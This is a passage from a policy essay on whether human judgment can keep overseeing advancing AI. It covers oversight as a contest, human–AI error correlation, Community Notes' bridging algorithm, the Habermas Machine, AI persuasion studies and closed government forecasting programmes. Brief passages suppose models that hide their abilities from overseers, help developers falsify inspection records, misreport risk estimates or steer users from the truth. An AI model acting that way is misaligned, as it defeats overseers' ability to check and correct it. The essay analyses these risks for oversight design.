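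Other oversight tasks are contests, in which the overseer's chance of success depends on how capable the opponent is. A model that tries to hide its abilities, for example, will hide them better if it is more capable. Whether a task is a contest therefore determines how long a gain in human judgment lasts. Suppose a review panel and a model start out evenly matched, and the model then improves by 100 points a year on the Elo scale used in chess. The panel improves its procedures once, and this is also worth 100 points.

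| Years later | Contest, old procedures | Contest, better procedures | Fixed task, better procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 15% | 24% | 64% |
| 4 | 9% | 15% | 64% |

The better procedures give the panel exactly one extra year in the contest, but the panel keeps the whole gain in the fixed task because the difficulty never changes. Regulators can therefore make gains in judgment last longer by writing rules that turn contests into fixed tasks. For example, a limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a ban on "dangerous" models, because inspectors can measure how much electricity a data centre uses even if the model is more capable than they are.

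This reply has limits. A capable enough model might help its developer falsify the records, which would turn the inspection back into a contest. Obvious errors also become rarer as AI improves, so a reviewer who can catch only those will catch a smaller share of all errors. And if more capable models can do more damage, society may need more competence even for tasks that stay the same.

### Authority and values

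A second reply is that being more accurate doesn't entitle anyone to decide. Even if an AI system could predict exactly how many deaths a release would cause and how many lives it would save through medical research, people would still have to choose whether to accept the trade-off. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly say that augmentation can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In such cases, society may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep people in charge. In the hotel-review experiment, the loss was four percentage points, or 40 extra mistakes in every 1,000 reviews.

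This is a good argument for leaving the decision with people, but it doesn't make their decisions better. Decisions also depend less on values than one might expect. Suppose an official refuses to release any model with more than a 1 percent chance of enabling a serious attack. An AI adviser that reports 0.5 percent when the true figure is 2 percent will reverse the decision without changing the official's values. So an official who wants to keep real authority needs an independent way to check the estimate.

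### Copies that make the same mistakes

People may be able to provide that check even when they are less accurate than AI, because they make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model will make mostly the same mistakes, and in Kohli's experiment even models from different families shared many errors. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically.

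How much a person can add depends on both accuracy and independence. Let the AI's typical error be *a*, the person's typical error be *h*, and the correlation between their errors be *r*, and assume that neither is biased. Moving a small share *w* of the weight from the AI's estimate to the person's changes the variance of the combined estimate by roughly −2*w*(*a*² − *rah*). This is an improvement only if

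*r* < *a*/*h*

If the person and the AI both have a typical error of 10 days, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the best average of their estimates has a typical error of about 7.7 days. If the person's typical error is 20 days instead, the best average gives the person about 14 percent of the weight, and its typical error is 9.6 days, barely better than the AI's 10. In that second case, the person's estimate should get no weight if the correlation is 0.5 or more. As AI gets more accurate, people have to be more independent of it to contribute anything. That is hard for officials who learned most of what they know about a question from the same AI.

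Shared errors also limit what AI can gain from forming collectives. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, much further than the ten best bots did, though weak members probably caused some of the extra gap. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the same tools, all using GPT-4.1, an older model. At most one of the six did better than the single agent. The other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points and cost more relative to their performance.

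Newer models have not clearly changed this. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and scores differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four comparisons. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability.

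But AI collectives aren't necessarily harmless. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of adding agents follows the same laws as adding computers, and depends on the structure of the task. Under Amdahl's law, the best known of these, if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times faster than one agent could. But if almost all of the job can be divided, a huge team can be very useful.

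Mathematical proof seems to suit large teams of AI agents. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. A computer can check a proof, so only one attempt has to succeed. If each of 10,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent. Like human groups, AI collectives are therefore likely to be good at finding cyberattacks and much worse at judging whether a model is safe.

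### What institutions can repair

The last reply is that some failures aren't caused by a lack of intelligence, so more of it won't fix them. In Han's card experiment, a large model did badly because it never received the decisive clues. In another experiment, he gave a group of models several reports that all repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate didn't correct the mistake, but checking each report against the original record did. Small models that used this check beat a much larger model without it by 68 percentage points.

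Han also simulated groups in which some members had a reason to lie. When an auditor inspected 10 percent of reports and members who lied could face penalties later, the group's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 53.5 percent. Giving members better information without audits raised it only to about 40 percent. But penalties had no effect, however severe, when auditors could not tell false reports from true ones.

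However, stronger models made some of these procedures redundant. Han tested three of them on more advanced models: tracking which record is the latest, using credentials to route questions to the right expert, and screening reports from members with a reason to mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from correct rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could partly do without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any test because it could work out from the raw records what the rules would have supplied.

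Han's evidence comes from AI models and simulated agents in mostly artificial tasks, and the tests on advanced models used only ten trials per condition. The audit results describe simulated liars, but when Han gave real language models a chance to misreport, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Human institutions can also fail in more varied ways than the models and agents Han tested.

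The distinction still helps in deciding what to build. A ministry's procedure for sorting and summarising documents will probably become unnecessary as AI improves, because a good enough model can do the same work from the documents. The power to obtain those documents will remain necessary. When the House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment, it was asking for information that no model, however intelligent, could reconstruct from the redacted version.

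## AI tools built to improve collective reasoning

The main answer to the objection that AI will outpace human judgment is that people can reason with AI's help, so their judgment improves as models do. Some of this help is already available, since AI forecasts now roughly match those of superforecasters on short-term questions.

Better models don't help every kind of thinking equally. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes understanding the world, as in forecasting or policy analysis, from building new technologies. Builders usually get quicker feedback. A programmer can see right away whether a program runs, while an analyst may wait years to find out whether a policy worked. AI is easiest to train where feedback is quick, so without a deliberate effort it will probably improve faster at building technologies than at understanding the world. The essay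 therefore recommends work that AI companies have little reason to do and that more computing power won't make unnecessary, such as experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when they can't check the answer.

The author also thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want one, and that well-calibrated beliefs about the risk would more than halve it. This is one person's guess, but if it is even roughly right, good advice to a few companies and governments would be very valuable.

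### Five proposals

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for "collective epistemics", meaning the ways in which people share information and work out what to trust.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it produces | Who would have to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Web pages, readers' ratings and AI predictions of those ratings | Short notes with sources beside misleading claims | Readers, through a browser or platform |
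| Rhetoric highlighting | A text and the works it cites | Flags on misleading sentences, with one-line explanations | Writers, peer reviewers, journalists and legislative staff |
| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past claims, predictions and promises | A record of how many held up, by topic | Readers, investors and employers |
| Epistemic virtue evals | AI systems' answers to test questions | Public rankings for bias, flattery and calibration | AI developers, journalists and anyone choosing a system |
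| Provenance tracing | Documents and their citations | A chain from each claim back to the original evidence | Researchers and the builders of other AI tools |

An official could use several of these tools when reading a developer's safety report. Provenance tracing would show the official which test supports a reassuring sentence, and reliability tracking would list which of the developer's earlier assurances had turned out to be true. The evals would help the official choose an AI system to help read the report. One eval, a "flip test", swaps the names of two companies in a question to see whether a model favours its own maker.

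Most of these tools are still proposals. Forethought knows of early prototypes for reliability tracking and some working parts for rhetoric highlighting. It sees no obvious technical obstacle to provenance tracing. Only the first tool has a large working version, which covers one social network.

Cost limits some of the tools more than others. Forethought guesses that an AI system needs about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) to decide whether a post needs a note and write one, which costs 1 to 10 cents. That is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Rhetoric highlighting could need five calls to a model for every sentence. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, would use 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that to read the news, though a ministry might pay it to read a document that will determine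 whether a model goes on sale.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people dare to publish. Suppose a misleading claim gains a company 1 if nobody notices and loses it 4 in reputation if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the company gains 0.5 on average by making the claim (0.9 minus 0.4), but if the chance is 30 percent, it loses 0.5 (0.7 minus 1.2). A tool could raise the chance that much even if only journalists used it. But if voters and customers don't care about exposed lies, the penalty is close to zero, and honesty won't be the better choice however good the tool is.

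### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes on X puts the first proposal into practice. Volunteers write short notes under posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the algorithm. It replaced a simple rule that accepted any note with at least 84 percent helpful ratings, which a large enough faction could satisfy by itself. The new algorithm predicts how each rater *u* will rate each note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

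predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is *i*ₙ, its helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and the note appears only if this score is at least 0.40.

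In an invented example, two notes have ten raters each, eight from one camp and two from the other. All the raters are equally lenient, so *i*ᵤ is zero, and *μ* is 0.4.

| | First camp (8 raters, *f*ᵤ = −1) | Second camp (2 raters, *f*ᵤ = +1) | Helpful ratings | Note's viewpoint *f*ₙ | Note's score *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 helpful | 0 helpful | 80% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 6 helpful | 2 helpful | 80% | +0.125 | 0.475 |

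For Note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint accounts for most of Note A's popularity, so the note gets a low score and stays hidden. Although Note B has the same share of helpful ratings, it appears because both camps mostly liked it.

The algorithm has no data on which camp a rater belongs to. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ than on the viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and gives a note a high score only when viewpoint can't explain its ratings. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm then drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time and runs again. This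 removes careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove someone who was right when most people were wrong.

### What the notes change

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes from this kind of algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes from the 84 percent rule, the reduction was 22 percent. In a later survey, notes from the chosen version of the algorithm reduced agreement by 26 percent. When Twitter showed notes to a random subset of users, they were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts with notes.

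Those researchers worked at Twitter, but outsiders have found large effects too. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that didn't, and found that notes reduced later reposts by an average of 61.2 percent. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method on data from spring 2023 and found a drop of 46.1 percent, close to what Chuai's team found for the same months.

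A note can only prevent reposts made after it appears, so timing matters a great deal. An earlier version of the study by Chuai's team, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), reported that half of the public notes appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post, whereas the average post had half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, only about 13 percent of reposts come after 18.1 hours, and a note that prevents 61 percent of those prevents about 8 percent of the total. A note that appeared after four hours would prevent about 39 percent. Publishing notes faster could therefore matter more than any improvement in their wording.

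Only 10.1 percent of Community Notes were ever shown publicly. Many of the rest were presumably bad or unnecessary, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm also suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes. Notes also don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the people they correct (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

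### Facts that divide the raters

Bridging works worst where public reasoning most needs help. During the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026, a false claim spread on X that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of the fifty notes written to correct the claim appeared, because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could verify. When only one camp accepts a correction, the equation treats it as a viewpoint, as it did Note A. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) conclude in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that this weakness is part of the design.

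Organised groups can exploit systems that let users rate notes on misleading posts. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The author of the misleading post then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to a Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost that status. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

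In AI oversight, a bridging algorithm could help a public consultation identify the concerns that enthusiasts and critics of AI share. It would be less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If opinion on that question split into camps, as it did among the forecasters who disagreed about extinction, the algorithm would hide both camps' answers, including the right one.

### AI writers and human raters

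Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. The arrangement follows *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. This is a direct test of whether a tool for collective reasoning improves as AI improves.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86 percent in the first year. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer, based on its Grok models, produced 52 percent of those notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60 percent of the time. People still contributed a great deal, since 30 percent of the posts with a public note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues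 work for the company, but the notes and ratings are public, so others can check most of these results.

An independent field test also favoured AI. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes written by an AI system over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Fewer of the AI notes reached the public (13 percent against 18 percent), but they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. In an analysis of individual ratings, AI notes scored about 10 points higher out of 100 than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. The AI did best on medicine and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage in spotting AI-generated content.

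The time volunteers spend rating notes now limits how many notes reach the public. In practice, a note needs ten ratings to be made public, and more than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer. The company's AI writer produces 52 percent of the public notes with 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it predicts which posts will earn a note and deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad. If all ratings produced public notes at that rate, there would be about 2.4 times as many public notes as now. Beyond that, the number could grow only as fast as the time volunteers give, however good the AI became.

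The volunteers may also lose interest. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after one of theirs reaches the public, so volunteers may stop writing if AI notes keep being published instead of theirs. Miller and colleagues hope that raters will stay because more of the notes they rate now reach the public.

Forethought's version for the whole internet would get around the shortage of raters by using AI to predict what readers will find helpful. It would publish notes based on those predictions, then check the predictions against readers' reactions. This would be much faster, but people would be correcting decisions after publication instead of making them.

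### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes chooses among finished texts, but a group that needs a joint position may not have a suitable text to choose. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine for this situation and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can lead people to agreement.

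Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses them to write revised drafts and picks a new winner in the same way.

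The voting rule compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose the system predicts that two people would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two. The rule tends to pick a statement that most people find acceptable, even if few would have written it.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each group wrote a statement for the group, and the others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. This modest advantage over amateurs doesn't show that the machine can replace a professional mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the whole process. The revised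 statements included dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position, and the results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that was representative of the British population.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a mistake the group shares at the start can end up in a well-written group statement. Its results concern agreement, not accuracy. It would suit the part of a regulator's decision that depends on values, such as how much delay to medical research is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. It could do harm on a technical question, where a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one is usually wrong. Dissenters also have to trust the model's prediction of how they would vote, although they can object once they see the draft.

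The Habermas Machine's cycle of drafting, criticism and revision has since appeared on X. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a pilot there in which an AI drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it until its rating as helpful is stable or two weeks have passed. The pilot uses people's actual ratings instead of predicted rankings. Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, is also one of the two researchers behind the field test of AI-written notes.

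Tools made for public deliberation have been slower to adopt AI. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compares seven platforms, only three of which use AI. Pol.is groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. BCause turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, and DemocraticReflection collects an audience's reactions during a live event and feeds them back to the speakers. A review panel could use a map like BCause's to notice a fact that one member mentioned once and nobody followed up.

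### When the tool is wrong

All these tools depend on some measure of quality, often people's approval. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that the measure will matter more as AI takes over building the tools. Anyone with enough computing power will then be able to make strong tools quickly, and the hard part will be knowing which ones to trust.

The most serious danger is epistemic misalignment, in which a reasoning tool steers its users away from the truth without their noticing. The jury theorem shows how this could happen without any bad intent. Suppose a developer trains a tool to give whichever of two answers most raters prefer. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the true answer, a majority of 1,001 raters will almost certainly teach the tool the truth. But on subtler questions, where a false answer sounds slightly better and each rater has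 only a 45 percent chance of preferring the true one, the majority will teach the tool the false answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. More feedback makes the tool worse on those questions, and users who find the same false answers convincing won't notice.

How serious this is depends on whether the truth eventually comes out. Forethought worries least about forecasting, where the tool can be checked against events, and most about conceptual research, where an explanation can satisfy people without being right. Developers could ask a second AI to judge the first, but then someone has to check the second. Community Notes falls somewhere in between, because X's AI writer learns from what people found helpful rather than from what is true. Still, Miller and colleagues cite a study which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. An AI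 adviser on whether a model has hidden motives would be close to the worst case, because nobody has verified answers to train it on.

A bad tool can also be hard to replace, because undeserved trust in it sustains itself when people rely on the tool to judge what to trust. This is called trust lock-in. For example, an agency that asks its AI assistant which assistant to buy has no independent check on the answer. The agency could instead test its current assistant and a rival on questions whose answers it already knows. If the current assistant is right 80 percent of the time and the rival 90 percent, the rival will score higher on a 200-question test more than 99 percent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. This method doesn't work for questions without known answers, where misalignment is also hardest to detect.

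Dependence on AI makes both problems worse, because people who stop practising may lose the ability to notice errors. Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn of "cognitive deskilling" in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. More simply, an agency could have its analysts answer a few questions each month before they see the AI's answers. That would keep them in practice and preserve their independence, which makes a less accurate person's judgment worth including in an average.

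A company or government with the best tools can understand events sooner than its rivals, turn that into money or influence, and use those to stay ahead. X is a small example. Its terms forbid developers to use its content to train frontier models, while the company's own AI note writer includes a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. The company has limited its advantage by publishing the writer's code and giving it the same access to posts and the same quotas as everyone else's. Even so, the company's models now write most of the public corrections on its network, and a mistake those models share could appear in thousands of notes at once.

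Forethought's remedies fit some of these dangers better than others. Open tools that outsiders can audit are a good defence against trust lock-in, because people can then use evidence to argue about which tool deserves trust. Organisations with public-spirited aims but little money could concentrate on testing other people's tools, which is cheaper than building their own. Researchers could also train models only on material from before a certain date and ask them what happened next, which would test long-range forecasts fairly without waiting for years. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment itself.

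It also recommends getting some tools into use early, even imperfect ones, which seems to risk lock-in. The argument for doing so is that some tool will have the advantage of coming first anyway, and it should be one built by careful people. That is reasonable for a tool whose errors will show up, such as a forecaster, but even careful builders can't yet tell whether a tool for conceptual research is good enough to deserve that advantage.

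### The same abilities used to persuade

An AI that can explain a true claim in terms each listener accepts can usually do the same for a false one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers.

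Persuasion seems to be much weaker when the AI has to hide it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

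This partly eases the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics through ordinary conversations. But the experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. A shift of one percentage point among ten million voters is also 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Open persuasion had the larger effect, so warning people that they are talking to an advocate may not protect them much.

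An AI company that wanted a lenient rule could therefore lobby for it without deception, by offering every legislator a patient, well-informed advocate for its position. A 21-point shift would raise support from 40 to 61 percent. Legislators may be harder to persuade than the experiment's participants, but they also have little time to check what they hear.

AI's effect on collective judgment depends on whether it is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, which Forethought calls asymmetric persuasion. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single AI adviser moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it, and a debate between two AI advisers did better. Tools that let a listener check a claim, such as provenance tracing, should also favour the truth, because a false claim is less likely to trace back to good evidence. Tools that only make arguments clearer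 or more agreeable don't favour the truth, and would also be useful to lobbyists.

### The comparison with the internet

People expected the internet to improve public reasoning too, and readers of Douglas's post warned that AI could disappoint in the same way. Chatbot companies, like social networks, want people to come back, and flattering users is one way to get them to. If good tools for reasoning have to compete with more enjoyable ones, they may help a small group of users while public reasoning gets worse overall.

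One reply is that the internet's record is better than this suggests. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, point out that Tim Berners-Lee designed the web to help scientists at the CERN physics laboratory collaborate, and that it later supported the largest collaborative projects in history, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia and the angriest social networks use the same internet, so the results depended heavily on what people built and what they rewarded. On a platform where anger spreads easily, Community Notes rewards agreement between opponents and cuts the later spread of misleading posts by about half.

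AI also changes the cost of checking claims. The internet made publishing a claim nearly free, but checking one still took a person an afternoon. If an AI system can check a post for 10 cents or less, fact-checkers can cover far more of what people read. But the same systems also make misleading claims cheaper to produce, and people can post those claims without first getting approval from ten strangers in opposing camps.

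Douglas accepted much of the warning and expected current AI systems to make matters both better and worse by default. The case for building these tools now is that people's habits with AI are still forming and will probably be harder to change later.

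## Whether institutions would adopt the methods in time

A method lowers risk only if people with authority use it before they make the most important decisions, and the sixth premise is that they will. The American and British governments have already tried crowd forecasting, in which many people submit probabilities and a formula or a market combines them. Three of the programmes attracted thousands of forecasters but have since closed, and the published accounts of them don't mention any decision that changed as a result.

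### Three programmes that closed

In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where officials traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there over ten years, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). One insider estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times. Agencies also circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but none of the 25 people interviewed for the study knew of any attempt to use the project's polling methods in a finished report.

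The market's main problem was that no office wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA decided that running a mature system was not its job, and the funding ran out in 2020. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) calls this gap between research and regular use the "valley of death", a term it takes from the Pentagon.

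Britain's Cosmic Bazaar began in April 2020 as a forecasting contest for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reported that only about 200 of them took part regularly each month. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. According to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, though its work may resume at a London research institute.

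The third programme started at Georgetown University as Foretell, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved to the research organisation RAND in February 2024. That year its members made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*. In May 2025, RAND still wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative's website is now a read-only archive.

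| Programme | When it ran | Forecasters | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence prediction market | 2010 to 2020 | 4,300 | 10 to 20 citations in finished reports |
| Cosmic Bazaar | April 2020 to at least February 2023 | 2,000 by 2023 | Intelligence analysis; no named decision |
| INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative | February 2022 to at least May 2025 | Several thousand | RAND's research for government; no named decision |

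INFER (2023) said that both its platform and Cosmic Bazaar had a positive impact on policy, but it gave no example. Some forecasts may have influenced ministers in briefings that remain secret. However, one person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed advised supporters of forecasting to collect a few stories about accurate forecasts that had changed senior officials' decisions, which suggests that even insiders knew of few such stories.

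Insiders were also too hopeful, or at least expected adoption too soon. Ciocca and colleagues asked insiders how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74 percent. That period runs until about 2032, so they may still be right.

### Why officials ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees how to turn forecasting experiments into permanent programmes, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Officials' career incentives came up in 60 percent of interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56 percent, and ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy in 48 percent. Only 8 percent mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and 8 percent that the methods were hard to understand. Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have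 been more inclined to blame the agencies than the platforms or methods.

Career incentives can discourage adoption. A crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as that of a manager with 20 years' experience of the region. It also leaves a record of each analyst's mistakes. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 50 forecasts a year at 90 percent confidence will still be wrong about five times, and a hostile committee could single out those five.

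How an agency uses this record therefore affects how candid its analysts are. Because the Brier score rewards honesty, an analyst judged on average accuracy has a reason to report what they believe. But suppose an analyst who thinks an event is 90 percent likely reports 70 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the analyst receives a penalty of 0.98 instead of 1.62. An agency that investigates only the worst failures will therefore teach its staff to hedge. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) suggests that something like this may explain why intelligence forecasts have been more underconfident on important questions than on minor ones.

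Mandel mainly criticized an earlier comparison, which found that the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those in analysts' reports. Mandel argued that analysts and traders worked under such different conditions that it would be hard to say why the market did better, if it did. Some of the officials' doubts were therefore reasonable, but others came from not having looked at the market. One former analyst had assumed it was for bored colleagues without a real job.

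The forecasts also often didn't show how an official's decision would change the risk. Suppose a crowd gives a 10 percent chance that criminals will use a certain AI model in a serious attack this year, and everyone thinks the government is 80 percent likely to allow its release. The chance of an attack might be 12 percent if the model is released and 2 percent if it isn't, which averages out at 10 percent (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). Or it might be 10 percent either way, because attackers already have the model. The crowd's forecast is the same in both cases, but an official should probably block the release only in the first. Asking for separate forecasts for release and delay solves this problem, but only one of the two will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast.

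Even when a forecast is relevant, the wording of a report can hide large changes in it. Ciocca and colleagues note that American intelligence standards define "likely" as anything from 55 to 80 percent, so a crowd's forecast could rise from 56 to 79 percent and an analyst could still describe the event as "likely."

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a forecast can reveal a secret. If an officer who knows about a planned raid buys shares that pay out if it happens, and the price jumps from 20 to 80 cents, everyone on the platform will suspect a raid is coming. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers it very hard to reconcile such trading with rules that limit secrets to those who need them. AI companies would have the same worry about employees who forecast on a shared platform. An open platform avoids the leak, but its members could not have seen the evidence that Anthropic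 redacted from METR's assessment. Of the 18 people interviewed by Samotin and colleagues who expressed a preference, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both.

Many interviewees thought a single senior sponsor could overcome most of the resistance. If the president's briefing regularly included crowd forecasts, offices that wanted the president's attention would start supplying them. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Critics expected analysts to treat this as a formality, which seems likely wherever no senior reader cares about their response. A sponsor would bring change faster than a requirement, but the change would be less durable because senior officials change jobs.

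### How much time is left

Forecasts of when AI will become extremely capable differ by about two decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its authors all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless society deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

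The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The difference between the questions doesn't explain the gap, since beating top experts at nearly everything is at least as hard as beating good professionals at desk work.

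The later dates deserve somewhat less weight because the panel answered in April and May, months before METR reported Anthropic's acceleration, and because experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. Its forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Before this update, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

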